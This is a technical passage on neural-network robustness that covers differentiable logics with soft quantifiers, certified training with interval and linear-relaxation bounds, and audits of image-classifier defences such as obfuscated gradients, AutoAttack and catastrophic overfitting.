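With the plain sum, the two scores cancel at every x, so the violation for a single "for all" is zero, even though one of the two conditions fails at each point except x = 0. Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL) has this sum as a second kind of "and", alongside log-sum-exp. DL2 clips the scores, which prevents the cancellation, and one of its two versions is zero exactly when the other is. With log-sum-exp and two conditions, the two versions differ by at most (log 2)/p.

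The choice also affects training when both versions detect the violation. With one "for all", a DL2 search ends at x = 1 or x = −1, where only one condition fails, so training uses the gradient for that condition alone. With two, each condition has its own search and gradient, which takes twice the computation. For a classifier with ten classes, separate quantifiers for the wrong classes would require nine searches per image.

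### Soft quantifiers

Capucci (2025), in *On Quantifiers for Quantitative Reasoning*, proposes quantifiers that average over a probability distribution on the region. For violation scores they are

for all, with hardness p: (1/p) log E[e^(pv)]

there exists, with hardness p: −(1/p) log E[e^(−pv)]

The first formula is the large-batch limit of averaged log-sum-exp. As p falls to 0, both formulas approach the plain mean. As p grows, "for all" approaches the maximum and "there exists" approaches the minimum. Training on random noise and training on the worst case therefore correspond to the small-p and large-p limits of the "for all" formula. In the linear example with one input and p = 5, "for all" gives 0.04 and "there exists" gives −1.04, while the true maximum and minimum are 0.5 and −1.5.

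Strictly, the limit is the essential supremum, which ignores any set of points with probability zero. If v is continuous and the distribution reaches every part of the region, it equals the maximum. The two can differ for properties such as "for all x in [−1, 1], x ≠ 0", whose DL2 loss is a positive constant at x = 0 and zero elsewhere. The maximum is that constant, but the essential supremum is 0, so the property counts as true even under the hardest quantifier in the family.

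Soft quantifiers also commute with a soft "and" of the same hardness, because the average of a sum of exponentials is the sum of their averages. For the scores x and −x with p = 5, both orders give 0.68. But training objectives usually mix hardnesses. In *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026), Capucci, Atkey and colleagues use an objective with an exact supremum over the region, a soft "and", and a mean over the data. They call the mean a 1-quantifier, but it corresponds to p = 0 in the formula above. For the earlier pair of data points with worst scores of 0.5 and −2, the mean is −0.75, while p = 1 gives −0.11.

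Soft quantifiers still have no proof system. Proofs rely on chaining: if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C. Capucci tried assigning a penalty to "A entails B" by applying the soft "for all" to the score of B minus the score of A. For chaining to work, the penalty for "A entails C" must not exceed the sum of the penalties for "A entails B" and "B entails C", but Capucci found that it can.

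For example, take two equally likely inputs and two steps, each of which raises the score by log 3 at the first input and leaves it unchanged at the second. With p = 1, each step has the value log((3 + 1)/2) = log 2, for a total of log 4. Taking both steps at once gives log((9 + 1)/2) = log 5, which is larger, so chaining fails. Chaining works for the plain mean and for the exact maximum, but not for the cases between them. Capucci concludes that the usual algebraic framework for proof systems is inadequate for this logic.

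### The adequacy theorem

Capucci and colleagues object that DL2's theorem gives a logical meaning only to a loss of exactly zero, which training never reaches in practice. In QLL, every proof has a number called its validity. The axiom "A entails A" has validity 1, and each rule combines the validities of its premises. At p = 1, for example, the proof that "A or A" entails A has validity 1/2. As a loss, this is log 2, the same amount that summed log-sum-exp adds when a condition appears twice. The provability of a formula is the supremum of the validities of its proofs.

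The theorem applies to a quantifier-free specification φ, a labelled data point and one input x. The basic propositions stand for the labels and the network's outputs at x. Then

e^(−loss of φ at x) = satisfaction of φ at x = provability of φ at x

The first equality is a definition, and the second is the theorem's main claim, that no proof has a validity above e^(−loss) and that proofs exist that reach this bound or come arbitrarily close to it. This holds for every value of the loss and every hardness, including the exact max and min. In the linear example, the provability is e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61 at the violating corner and e^(0.5) ≈ 1.65 at the centre. A provability of at least 1 corresponds to a loss of at most 0.

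Capucci and colleagues also derive a yes-or-no version, in which φ holds if and only if its provability is positive. But e^(−loss) is positive for every finite loss, however bad the violation, so this version cannot match the usual meaning of robustness. A threshold of 1 works when "and" and "or" are the exact max and min. At finite hardness, a soft "or" can still meet this threshold when both of its alternatives fail.

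The theorem shows exactly what the loss means at each point, but a training step can raise satisfaction at one point and lower it at another. In the earlier example with the score θ₁ + 2xθ₂ and both weights at 0, a step of size 0.1 changes the score from 0 to −0.5 at x = 1 and from 0 to 0.3 at x = −1. Satisfaction rises from 1 to 1.65 at the first point and falls from 1 to 0.74 at the second, so the universal property goes from true to false because it now fails at x = −1.

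Capucci and colleagues handle the quantifier outside the logic, through an adversarial search that they say "discharges the quantifier". This would be correct if the search always found the greatest loss, because the lowest provability in the region is e^(−greatest loss), but PGD does not guarantee this. They acknowledge that their calculus handles "for all" only over finite sets, as a long conjunction, and cannot handle a quantifier over all perturbations of a 28 × 28 image. They plan to add soft quantifiers based on integrals, with a separate hardness for each variable, and hope to overcome the difficulties that Capucci met in 2025.

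### What proof assistants have checked

The machine-checked proofs also do not cover continuous quantifiers. In 2024, Affeldt and colleagues removed quantifiers from LDL and formalised the simpler core language that remained in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. They defined soundness relative to ordinary true-or-false logic instead of provability in LJ, so a formula with the value that stands for "true" must be true, and likewise for "false". The proofs cover Gödel and product logic in full, but DL2 and STL only for formulas without negation. DL2 has no rule for negating a whole formula's value, and STL is unsound once negation is allowed. Before this work, no one had established whether STL was sound in any form.

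The 2026 extension by Affeldt and colleagues adds proof systems for DL2 and for the limiting form of STL in which "and" is the exact minimum, and gives machine-checked proofs that these systems are sound. Previously, only the fuzzy logics had such systems. The extension also generalises the team's formal version of L'Hôpital's rule, which they use to prove that some versions of "and" have positive derivatives. As the paper defines these logics, their formulas contain connectives and, for DL2 and STL, comparisons, but no quantifiers, and none of the paper's listed contributions concerns quantifiers. Capucci and colleagues report that Janis Bailitis has also mechanised QLL in Rocq, but QLL also lacks continuous quantifiers.

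The checked theorems therefore let us conclude from a logic's numerical value that a statement is true at one input. Extending that conclusion to the whole ball requires an upper bound on the violation score over the ball, and none of these logics computes one.

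## Upper bounds on the worst case

A certified upper bound U is never below the true maximum violation, so it cannot miss violations as sampling and search can. Since U is a formula in the weights, training can lower it directly, without first finding a worst input. But U can be positive even when the property holds, and training then changes a network that already satisfies the property.

### Interval bound propagation

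The cheapest such bound comes from interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower limit l and an upper limit u for every neuron, one layer at a time. The input ball under the max norm is a box with centre c = x̂ and radius r = ε in every coordinate. A linear layer Wx + b turns a box into a new one with

c′ = Wc + b and r′ = |W|r

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. They appear because each output is largest when every input sits at whichever end of its interval pushes that output up. A ReLU layer acts on the two ends:

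l′ = max(l, 0) and u′ = max(u, 0)

Subtracting the correct class's score from the others is one more linear step, and the largest upper limit after it is U.

In the linear example, the centre 0 maps to −b and the radius 1 maps to d · (1/d) = 1, so U = 1 − b. One pass of interval arithmetic therefore gives the exact maximum for any number of inputs, including the 784 for which random sampling fails.

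Intervals become inexact once a network has more layers. For example, a network can compute |x| on [−1, 1] as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer computes x and −x, which both lie in [−1, 1]. After the ReLUs both lie in [0, 1], so the computed interval for their sum is [0, 2], although the true maximum is 1. Reaching 2 would require x = 1 and x = −1 at once, but intervals do not record that the two neurons depend on the same input. For the property "output at most 1.5", the worst violation score is −0.5 while U is 0.5, so training on U penalises a network that satisfies the property everywhere.

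The penalty pushes the network towards a different function. On [−1, 1], the network s·ReLU(x) + t·ReLU(−x), with positive slopes s and t, has a maximum of max(s, t) but an interval bound of s + t. Checked with this bound, 0.75|x| passes and |x| fails, although even 1.5|x| satisfies the property.

Splitting the region at 0 removes the error, because one of the two ReLUs is zero on each half and the bound is then exactly 1. Complete verifiers use such splits, but the number of cases can double with every unstable ReLU, meaning one whose input can be positive or negative within the region.

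The errors also grow with depth. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, found that most linear layers multiply the radius by 10 to 100, while ReLU layers roughly halve it when the boxes are large. If each linear layer multiplies the radius by only 10 and each ReLU layer halves it, four linear layers with three ReLU layers between them multiply it by 1,250. A change of 2 brightness levels out of 255 then becomes an uncertainty of about ±10 in the scores. IBP training therefore starts with a tiny ball and enlarges it gradually.

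IBP training changes the network until the intervals are nearly exact. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, interval bounds left 65.5% of ReLUs unstable after PGD training but 1.2% after IBP training. The IBP network also had fewer active ReLUs on unmodified images, 26% compared with 37% after PGD training.

### Linear relaxations

CROWN, also known as DeepPoly, keeps track of how neurons depend on each other. It encloses each unstable ReLU, with input z between l < 0 and u > 0, between two straight lines:

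λz ≤ max(z, 0) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the ends of the ReLU's graph between l and u. The lower line has slope λ = 1 if u exceeds |l| and 0 otherwise, which keeps the area between the lines small. CROWN substitutes these lines backwards through the network until the output limits are linear functions of the input, and only then takes the maximum over the ball.

For |x|, the inputs to both ReLUs lie between l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (−x + 1)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and leaves 1, which proves that the output is at most 1.5.

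Such relaxations are usually tighter than intervals, while IBP applies to more kinds of network, as *Position* (2025) notes. But CROWN can be looser than IBP. For example, the single neuron y = max(x + w, 0) + 1, with x in [−1, 1] and w = 0.1, has a true minimum of 1, which IBP computes exactly. CROWN replaces the ReLU with the line x + w, which falls to −0.9, so its lower bound is 0.1.

### Tighter bounds that train worse networks

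A tighter bound penalises fewer harmless networks, so one would expect it to train better ones. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, tested this with five bounding methods, four image datasets and both fully connected and convolutional networks. They used the same method for training and for certification. Besides IBP and CROWN they tested

- hBox, which uses intervals at unstable ReLUs and exact linear relations elsewhere,
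- DeepZ, which encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines,
- CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the inner layers and CROWN for the last.

The table shows the share of test images certified for the convolutional networks, with ε = 0.3 for the first two datasets and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Tightness is the area under the curve of certified share against radius, measured on an MNIST network with standard training.

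| Method | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% | 52.0% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% | 47.1% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% | 40.0% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% | 34.0% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% | 31.5% | out of memory |

The loosest method won every column. Across all six pairings of network and dataset it lost only once, by 0.7 points to CROWN-IBP.

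The comparison with hBox shows that the optimisation must be the cause. Jovanović and colleagues prove that hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, so it certifies every image that IBP certifies on the same network. The best weights for hBox are therefore at least as good as the best weights for IBP, but gradient descent did not find them.

One of the two obstacles they point to is discontinuity. In the single-neuron example, suppose the property is y ≥ 0.5, with violation score 0.5 − y. For w between −1 and 0, CROWN uses the flat lower line and gives U = −0.5, which proves the property. Just above 0, it switches to the sloping line and U jumps to 0.5 − w. At w = 0.1, U is 0.4 and its derivative is −1, so training raises w. Lowering w by 0.1 would have given a proof, but the derivative does not reflect the jump.

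The other obstacle is sensitivity, which is how complicated U is as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights shift by δ along a fixed direction, IBP's bound is piecewise linear in δ. CROWN and DeepZ divide by u − l at every unstable ReLU, so their bounds are ratios of polynomials, and the degree multiplies from layer to layer. With three linear layers of 100 neurons each, the degree is at most 60,000. Such functions can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

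Five methods are too few to separate these causes, so an experiment that deliberately degraded IBP is more informative. Jovanović and colleagues widened the limits before each ReLU by an amount that varies between 0 and 1 in a sawtooth pattern with F jumps per unit. The average widening stays about the same as F grows. On MNIST, the certified share was 81.8% for F = 1, 79.9% for F = 100 and 57.0% for F = 1,000. A constant widening of 1, which is looser but continuous, gave 80.0%. A few jumps therefore lowered the certified share less than the extra looseness did, while many jumps lowered it far more. The sawtooth also multiplies the slope between jumps by 1 + F, so the jumps may not be the only cause of the decline.

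### Smoothing the loss

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) replaces the loss at the weights θ with its average when Gaussian noise is added to θ. The paper proves that this average is continuous and differentiable even if the original loss jumps. In the single-neuron example with noise of standard deviation 0.1, the derivative of the averaged bound at w = 0.1 is +1.58, so training now lowers w, towards values where the property can be proved.

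The first method estimates this derivative from differences in the loss at pairs of perturbed weights, which is slow but accounts for the jump. The second averages the gradients at perturbed weights and is up to 40 times faster, but it doesn't account for jumps. In the example, its average is −0.84, which still pushes w in the wrong direction. Since the second method also improved training, smoothing must have benefits beyond removing jumps.

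On a small CIFAR-10 network with ε = 2/255, the first method with CROWN certified 39.0% of images at a standard accuracy of 54.2%, while ordinary IBP training certified 37.7% at a standard accuracy of 48.1%. With ε = 8/255, IBP certified more images, 25.7% compared with 22.2%. Balauca and colleagues used the same complete verifier for every network, so the choice of verifier does not explain these differences. The faster method beat the best competitor on a larger five-layer network, but CROWN required too much computation for the seven-layer network that most researchers use.

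Careful tuning has since weakened the paradox without smoothing. On that seven-layer network with ε = 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues certified 60.9% of CIFAR-10 images with a blend of CROWN-IBP and IBP bounds, compared with 56.0% for IBP alone. Giving the tighter CROWN-IBP bound a larger share of the blend at the end of training helped at this radius, but its share had to be close to zero at ε = 8/255.

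### Mixing search and bounds

Müller and colleagues' method, SABR, computes interval bounds over a small box around a point that PGD finds. The box has radius λε, and the method shifts it if necessary to keep it inside the original ball. SABR trains on the attacked points themselves when λ = 0 and is the same as IBP when λ = 1.

For |x| on [−1, 1], suppose the search ends at x = 1. With λ = 0.5, SABR's small box is [0, 1] and its bound is 1, the true maximum. With λ = 0.75, the box is [−0.5, 1] and the bound rises to 1.5. But a bound on the small box may not hold on the rest of the ball. If the slope on the left is −2 instead of −1, a search that starts to the right of 0 still ends at x = 1, and with λ = 0.5 SABR still computes a bound of 1, although the output at x = −1 is 2.

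De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, combine the search and the bound by simple averaging, with a weight α between 0 and 1:

- CC-IBP averages the scores, which for a single violation score gives (1 − α)·v(x_adv) + α·U, where x_adv is the attacked point.
- MTL-IBP averages the losses, (1 − α)·L_adv + α·L_U.
- Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the losses, which gives L_adv^(1−α) · L_U^α.

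For |x| and the limit 1.5, the first mixture is α − 0.5, so it doesn't penalise the correct network when α is at most 0.5. All three mixtures, and SABR, rise continuously from the attack loss to the bound loss. De Palma and colleagues argue that being able to adjust the loss in this way matters more than the particular formula, and the methods performed similarly after careful tuning.

With ε = 2/255, the α with the best balance of standard and worst-case loss overestimated the worst-case loss. Its estimate on 100 held-out images was higher than the figure from a verifier run for 15 seconds on each class comparison, and that figure is itself an upper bound. A more accurate estimate would therefore have trained a worse network. A likely reason is that the bound term also makes the network easier to verify, which an accurate estimate of the loss would not reward.

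### Standard and certified accuracy in 2026

Each cell in the table gives standard accuracy, the share of test images classified correctly without perturbation, followed by certified accuracy, the verified rate for the class property. The first two rows come from the benchmark *CTBENCH*, for which Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained the main methods under equal conditions. The next four come from Kaulen and colleagues, and the last three from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. TinyImageNet has small photographs in 200 classes.

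| Training | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.3% / not tested | 91.3% / not tested | 48.0% / not tested |
| PGD | 88.7% / about 0% | 78.7% / about 0% | 46.8% / about 0% |
| IBP | 69.2% / 56.0% | 51.0% / 35.4% | 32.1% / 21.6% |
| CROWN-IBP blend | 76.3% / 60.9% | 52.5% / 34.4% | 30.8% / 22.2% |
| SABR | 80.2% / 64.4% | 54.9% / 35.0% | 40.6% / 28.9% |
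| MTL-IBP | 79.9% / 64.5% | 54.2% / 35.3% | 39.8% / 30.7% |
| CC-DIST | 81.6% / 64.6% | 55.1% / 35.5% | 43.8% / 27.9% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% / 65.1% | 53.7% / 35.8% | 40.1% / 28.2% |
| SortNet | 67.7% / 56.9% | 54.8% / 40.4% | 25.7% / 18.2% |

CC-DIST and AD-CERT add a teacher, a PGD-trained network that the new network is trained to imitate. CC-DIST matches the teacher's internal features, and AD-CERT matches its output probabilities at attacked points. SortNet is an architecture whose output can change only slowly with the input.

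At ε = 8/255, plain IBP's certified accuracy is within half a point of the best mixture's, so years of work have gained only a few points of standard accuracy there. At smaller radii, the mixtures are clearly better than IBP on both measures. Half-point differences between the newest methods mean little, because Kaulen and colleagues saw standard deviations of up to half a point between training runs. They also chose their settings on the test images, as is common in this field, and their results were almost always worse when they used separate images.

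The zeros for PGD come from ten images per setting, none of which the verifier could certify in 1,000 seconds. By the sample-size formula, ten failures out of ten show with 95% confidence only that the certified accuracy is below 26%. The contrast with certified training is still large. With ε = 2/255, 72.4% of images survived attack after PGD training, but it is unknown how many of them are truly robust. For IBP in the same benchmark, 56.1% survived attack and the verifier certified 56.0%, leaving only about 0.1% of images undecided.

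### From class robustness to "and" and "or"

The class property is an "and" of comparisons, one for each wrong class. Upper bounds for the separate comparisons combine into a bound for the "and" without adding error. If v₁ ≤ U₁ and v₂ ≤ U₂ throughout the region, then max(v₁, v₂) ≤ max(U₁, U₂). No error is added because the maximum of max(v₁, v₂) over the region is the larger of the two separate maxima.

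The same reasoning applies to any aggregator that never decreases when a score rises, including min, summed log-sum-exp and DL2's sums and products of clipped losses. It does not apply to Varnai and Dimarogonas's operator, which can decrease when a score rises. Interval arithmetic can also bound quantities other than class scores. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) uses it to bound a chosen specification function, such as accuracy, over ranges of weights instead of inputs.

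"Or" is harder to bound because separate bounds on its parts can prove only that one alternative holds throughout the region, whereas the formula lets the choice vary from point to point. For example, the statement "x ≤ 0 or −x ≤ 0" is true for every x in [−1, 1], and its violation score, min(x, −x), has maximum 0. Bounding the two parts separately gives U₁ = U₂ = 1, so the combined bound is 1, which falsely signals a possible violation. Training on separate bounds would push the network to satisfy a single alternative everywhere, which is a stronger property than the one intended.

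Linear relaxations can keep the dependence between the two arguments of min. Since min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b), the score here is x − ReLU(2x). CROWN's lower line for the ReLU has slope 0 or 1, and either slope gives an upper bound of 1 on the score. DeepZ's lower line has slope u/(u − l) = 1/2, where l and u are the bounds on the ReLU's input, so the score is at most x − x = 0, which is exact. Splitting the region at 0 also makes plain interval bounds exact, but a formula with many alternatives may need many splits.

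A soft "or" of two alternatives can be up to (log 2)/p below the exact minimum, so U ≤ 0 proves only the softened formula. To prove the original formula, U must be at most −(log 2)/p, or the program must compute U with the exact minimum.

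## Audits of networks that passed a gradient attack

The robustness figure in a paper usually comes from an attack that its authors ran on their own network. An auditor takes the same network and searches the same region harder, or in a different way. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that a defender must show that no attack can succeed, while a single successful attack is enough to break the defence.

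The best score a search finds can be lower than the greatest violation. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) calls the corresponding gap over a whole data distribution the network's obscurity to that attack. An audit tries to shrink the gap without changing the network. Training can lower the score the search finds either by reducing the greatest violation or by widening the gap.

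### Defences that block the gradient by design

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to resist an attacker with full access to the network, but none came with a proof. Seven had obfuscated gradients, meaning their design stops gradient ascent from raising the loss. The researchers broke six of these seven completely and one partly.

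Some of the seven pass the image through a step with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for instance, replaces each pixel value x with a list of l zeros and ones, in which entry k is 1 if x exceeds k/l. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The attack runs the real network on the forward pass, but on the backward pass it replaces this step with a similar function that has a useful derivative.

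Rounding has the same effect in the linear example. If the network rounds each coordinate to the nearest 0.1 before averaging, the score at the all-ones corner is still 0.5, but the gradient is zero wherever it exists, so PGD never leaves its starting point. An attack that ignores the rounding on the backward pass recovers the gradient 1/d, and one FGSM step from the centre reaches the corner.

Other defences change the image or the network at random, and the attack averages the gradient over many random draws. PixelDefend uses a generative model to move each image to a more probable one nearby. This computation is so deep that its gradients vanish or explode, so the attack replaces it on the backward pass as well.

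| Defence | Data | Accuracy in the original attack | Accuracy in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding and adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The audit could not reduce the claimed robustness of the two defences without obfuscated gradients, both of which used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy under attack. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made the network less robust, because the network with the encoding was trained against a weaker attack.

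The sample includes every eligible paper from one conference, so the auditors did not pick easy targets, but we cannot infer from it how common the fault is elsewhere. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports that Tramèr and colleagues later audited thirteen more defences and got the same result.

Athalye and colleagues also list five signs of a blocked gradient:

- one-step attacks beat longer ones,
- attacks that cannot see the gradient beat attacks that can,
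- random sampling finds violations that gradient search misses,
- a larger ball does not make the attack more successful,
- an attack with no limit on the perturbation still sometimes fails.

In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers came to treat the absence of these signs as sufficient evidence of robustness, although the signs do not cover every case.

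### Logit pairing

A training loss can also create the obstacle by accident. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) added a penalty that makes the logits of paired images similar. Adversarial logit pairing matches an image with its attacked version, and clean logit pairing matches two unmodified images. A related penalty, logit squeezing, discourages large logits. Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing add little computation because they need no attack during training. Kannan and colleagues reported that adversarial logit pairing raised accuracy under PGD on ImageNet from 1.5% to 27.9%.

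Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) varied the settings of PGD in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images at a perturbation radius of 0.3. The default attack takes 40 steps of 0.01, and the stronger one takes 200 steps of about 0.2.

| Training | Default, 1 start | Stronger, 1 start | Stronger, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
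| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| PGD | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| PGD and adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

With logit squeezing, about a third of the images had violations that the stronger search missed from one starting point but found from 10,000. Plots of the loss around an image show many local peaks, which explains the misses. The gradient is correct, but following it leads to one of these peaks instead of a violation, so computing it more accurately would not help. An attack that estimates slopes from differences in the score left accuracy at 54.1%, higher than PGD with large steps did.

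PGD training with adversarial pairing did better than PGD training alone under the default attack but worse under the strongest attack, though only by 2.3 points. On MNIST, adversarial pairing without adversarial training kept 88.9% accuracy under the strongest attack. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the small gains from adversarial pairing reflected real robustness or another distorted loss surface.

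Kannan and colleagues had not released their networks for the two methods that need little computation, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own. For those methods, the audit therefore tests the training procedure, not the original networks. For adversarial pairing, Mosbach and colleagues had an original network, trained on TinyImageNet, and reduced its accuracy from 31.8% to 3.6%.

### The AutoAttack re-evaluations

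Tailoring an attack to each defence takes expertise. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) instead introduced AutoAttack, which runs the same four attacks on every network and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of AutoPGD with different losses. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses no gradients.

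The second loss is there because cross-entropy can lose its gradient. If z_i are the logits and p_i the probabilities, the gradient for correct class y is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + the sum of p_i∇z_i over the other classes

When the network is very confident, p_y rounds to 1, the other probabilities round to 0, and the gradient becomes zero. Multiplying all logits by a large constant produces this effect without changing any predictions. In the linear example, a factor of 1,000 gives the correct class a lead of 500 at the centre. The wrong class then has probability e^(−500), which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, so PGD on cross-entropy cannot move.

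Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference of logits ratio:

−(z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

The ratio is positive only if the network misclassifies the input, and the division cancels any constant factor. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 89.5% under AutoPGD with cross-entropy and 0% under AutoPGD with a version of the ratio that targets chosen wrong classes.

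AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one of 49 deterministic networks, and in that case the two figures were within 0.03 points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. Some papers had used only part of the test set, so sampling error may partly explain the smallest drops, but it cannot explain the large ones. Several researchers did not reply or could not supply their networks, so the sample may not be representative.

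Adversarially trained networks held up much better. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%, and that of their MNIST network from 89.6% to 88.5%. The strongest single attack on the MNIST network was the gradient-free Square Attack, which is one of the warning signs above, but the effect was small.

Only one network in the study, an MNIST network trained with certified bounds, had a reported lower limit on accuracy to compare with the attack result. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, and a verifier had proved a minimum of 93.32%, so no attack could lower it by more than another 0.64 points.

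### Catastrophic overfitting

Training against FGSM takes much less computation than training against PGD because it needs only one attack step per image. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that FGSM training can work but sometimes fails suddenly. In this failure, which they called catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under PGD falls to zero within a few passes through the data, while the network continues to resist FGSM. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at radius 8/255, with 50 PGD steps and ten restarts.

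| Training | Unmodified images | Under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the centre | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
| FGSM from the centre, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% | 8 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

When one-step training succeeds, exact verification confirms the robustness. On small MNIST networks, an exact verifier proved 96.8% of test images robust at radius 0.1 after FGSM training from random starts, and 96.7% after PGD training.

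Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked a training run through the collapse. Around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also measured gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the input gradients at an image and at a random point in its ball. Alignment is 1 if the loss is linear in the ball, so FGSM then finds the exact maximum. Alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse.

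The effect also occurred in a one-layer network with four filters, where one filter became an edge detector that amplified small noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, attempts to trace the collapse to particular filters failed.

### How training hides a violation

A score with a single trainable weight shows how this can happen. Let x range over [−1, 1], and let

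v(x) = x − 0.5 − w · max(x − 0.8, 0)

At w = 0, FGSM jumps from the centre to x = 1 and finds the true maximum score, 0.5. The score at x = 1 is 0.5 − 0.2w, so training raises w. At w = 5, FGSM still jumps to x = 1, where the score is now −0.5, so the violation seems to have gone. But the true maximum is 0.3, at x = 0.8, and the score at the centre has not changed. The score that FGSM finds has fallen by 1, while the true maximum has fallen by only 0.2, so FGSM now underestimates the maximum by 0.8.

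A single step of 0.8 would find this violation, but the step of 1 used in training misses it. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) describe a similar pattern in a collapsed CIFAR-10 network trained with steps of 8/255. Its accuracy under FGSM stays high for a step of 6/255 but drops sharply for 2/255. They call this epsilon overfitting.

A falling loss at attacked points is weak evidence that a property holds over the whole input region, because the attack finds those points by following the gradient of the loss, and training changes that gradient.

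It is less clear whether training gains from the collapse. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights of an FGSM run every 25 batches and found that the collapse took 75 batches. Pan then moved in a straight line from an average of recent weights to the collapsed weights. Along this line, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while accuracy under ten-step PGD lost 69–77% of its value. Pan concludes that the weights drift because the move barely raises the loss, not because it lowers the loss.

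The percentages may understate the reward because the training labels were smoothed by 0.4. With ten classes, no prediction can then bring the loss below about 1.4, so a small percentage of the total can be a large part of what training can still reduce. The jump in FGSM accuracy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw also suggests a reward. Either way, the one-step loss does little to push training back to the robust weights.

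### Remedies, and how they fared

Wong and colleagues thought that random starts helped because the attacked points then cover the whole ball instead of only its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing ten-step PGD to use only corners. Accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD, so variety is unnecessary when the search is good. They attribute the benefit of a random start to shorter perturbations, over which the loss is closer to linear. After a random start, a step of size α and projection back into the ball, the root-mean-square change per coordinate is

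√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

For ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, this is about 7/255. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and early stopping gave 45.4% accuracy under PGD, almost the same as the 45.6% with random starts. At a radius of 10/255, random starts no longer prevented the collapse.

Their remedy, GradAlign, penalises low gradient alignment. It prevented the collapse even at 32/255, but training took about three times as long as with FGSM. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes checking for the collapse every 20 batches and switching temporarily to PGD when it begins. Teymourian and colleagues vary the step size at random and adapt its range to the curvature of the loss. Their method again uses variety as a remedy, but this does not contradict the corner experiment, which used a ten-step search.

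A check during training can miss a collapse if its attack is too weak. Pan's collapsed network kept 86% accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255, but ten-step PGD broke it. Teymourian and colleagues compare two input gradients that training computes anyway, one from before the attack step and one from after it. In their example, the agreement between these gradients began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD diverged.

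Many remedies still fail in some runs. Pan tabulates AutoAttack results from *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which covers 21 methods. One method designed to keep the loss locally linear averaged 32.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25 points between runs. A PGD figure can also be unreliable when training avoids the collapse. With the remedy in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), accuracy at 8/255 was 51.3% under 50-step PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack.

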